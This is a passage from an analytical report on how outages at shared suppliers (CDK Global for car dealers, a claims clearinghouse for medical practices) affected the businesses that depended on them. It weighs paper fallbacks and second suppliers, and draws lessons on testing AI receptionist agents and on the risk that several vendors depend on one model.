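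AIADA's *Dealerships Lost $1.02B in Business After CDK Cyberattack, Updated AEG Study Says* reports that Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated dealers' losses at $1.02 billion and 56,200 new-vehicle sales, or about $68,000 and just under four new cars per dealership. The estimate is modeled and counts sales lost during the outage even if the buyer came back later. PYMNTS's *June Auto Sales Reporting Thrown off by CDK Cyberattack* quotes an analyst at Cox Automotive, a supplier of services to dealers, who expected July to make up for any lost June sales. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that General Motors also expected some sales to move into the next quarter.

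### Paper and second suppliers

| Who | What they fell back on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Medical practices | Paper claims | Some insurers accepted only electronic claims; others took four weeks and rejected any with errors |
| Medical practices | Another clearinghouse | 48% of those who answered arranged one; one practice then had 9,000 claims denied |
| Car dealers | Pen and paper | Oil changes and similar work continued, but some dealers could not function |
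| 20 stores owned by Asbury Automotive Group | A system from another supplier, already in use | Minimal interruption |

The details about medical practices come from the two surveys, and some rest on a single respondent's comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes how dealers coped. Paper worked best for jobs that a firm could finish by itself, such as an oil change that a mechanic records by hand. A doctor who mails a paper claim still needs an insurer willing to process it.

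A second supplier helped most when the firm already had one before the outage. Asbury, a large dealer group, reported in a *Form 8-K* (2024) that its Koons stores in Maryland and Virginia did not run on CDK's main systems and continued almost as normal. CBT News notes that Asbury had acquired these 20 stores, so the protection may have been an accidental result of the purchase. A dealer with one store cannot split its business between two systems in this way.

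Switching during the crisis was much harder. In the follow-up survey, 54% of the practices that had stayed with Change cited the time it takes to switch as a reason, and 32% said that their record or practice management system didn't support a switch. Even large firms can struggle to leave a supplier. According to TipRanks' *Asbury Automotive wins preliminary injunction against CDK Global*, CDK had refused to transfer the data of four Asbury dealerships to a competitor until a court ordered it to.

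One medical respondent put the cost of setting up a backup clearinghouse at about $10,000, and another estimated $100,000 in unexpected costs from the outage. At those figures, ignoring running costs, a backup pays for itself only if the chance of such an outage during its useful life is above 10%. Few owners would have guessed that high before February 2024, so going without a backup was a reasonable choice for each practice, but together those choices left thousands of practices with the same weak point.

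### One good supplier or many

Sharing a supplier can still leave firms better off on average. Suppose a thousand dealers each run their own system, which fails on four days a year. On a typical day, about 11 of them are down and their customers can go elsewhere. If all thousand move to one supplier whose system fails on only two days a year, each dealer loses half as many days, but they are all down on the same two days and customers have nowhere else to go.

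How much an outage matters depends on whether customers can wait. Most people can wait two weeks to buy a car, but in the April survey of doctors, 25% of respondents said patients were still having trouble getting prescriptions filled. A supplier shared by home-care agencies would therefore need a better backup than one shared by car dealers, even if it failed no more often.

The gain in quality also depends on choosing the right supplier. In the Leapfrog tests, hospitals that used the largest record vendor averaged 67.4% and those that used the second largest averaged 54.5%, against about 60% overall. Popularity alone was therefore a poor guide to safety. Better-run hospitals may favor the largest vendor, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

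Every CDK dealer knew on the first morning of the outage that something was wrong, whereas the alleged fault in eClinicalWorks' drug warnings could affect thousands of practices without any of them noticing. One advantage of shared faults is that a single report can lead to a repair for everyone, though this depends on customers being free to report them and the vendor having a reason to act.

### From record systems to AI agents

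Certification of health record systems protected buyers only to the extent that the test resembled their own use of the product. If a test for AI receptionists had published questions, a vendor could tune its agent to handle only those calls, the same trick as the 16 drug codes. Apathy and colleagues recommend keeping the test questions secret from vendors. Leapfrog goes further by giving each hospital a slightly different test and running it on the system as installed. For a plumbing firm, that would mean test calls to its own agent, set up with the firm's price list and calendar.

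Agents would need more testing than record systems did. The eClinicalWorks program would presumably have failed every time someone asked for a drug outside its list, so one well-chosen question was enough to reveal the flaw. An agent's answers can vary from one try to the next and change when the vendor updates the model, so one correct answer is weak evidence that later answers will be correct.

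The two outages are a weaker guide, because both began with cyberattacks and neither involved AI. They show how far a failure can spread, but not how often agents will fail. Most small firms could also stop using an agent today more easily than a doctor could stop using a record system, because appointments are usually kept in a separate calendar and a person can answer the phone. Stopping becomes harder once the firm has let go of the person who used to answer the phone.

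A second vendor may also protect a firm less than it seems to. Asbury's Koons stores escaped most of the disruption because their software came from a different company. But two competing AI receptionists may rent the same model, and an outage of that model would stop both. The owner would have to ask each vendor which model it uses. The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS would also have had to ask about its hosting company.
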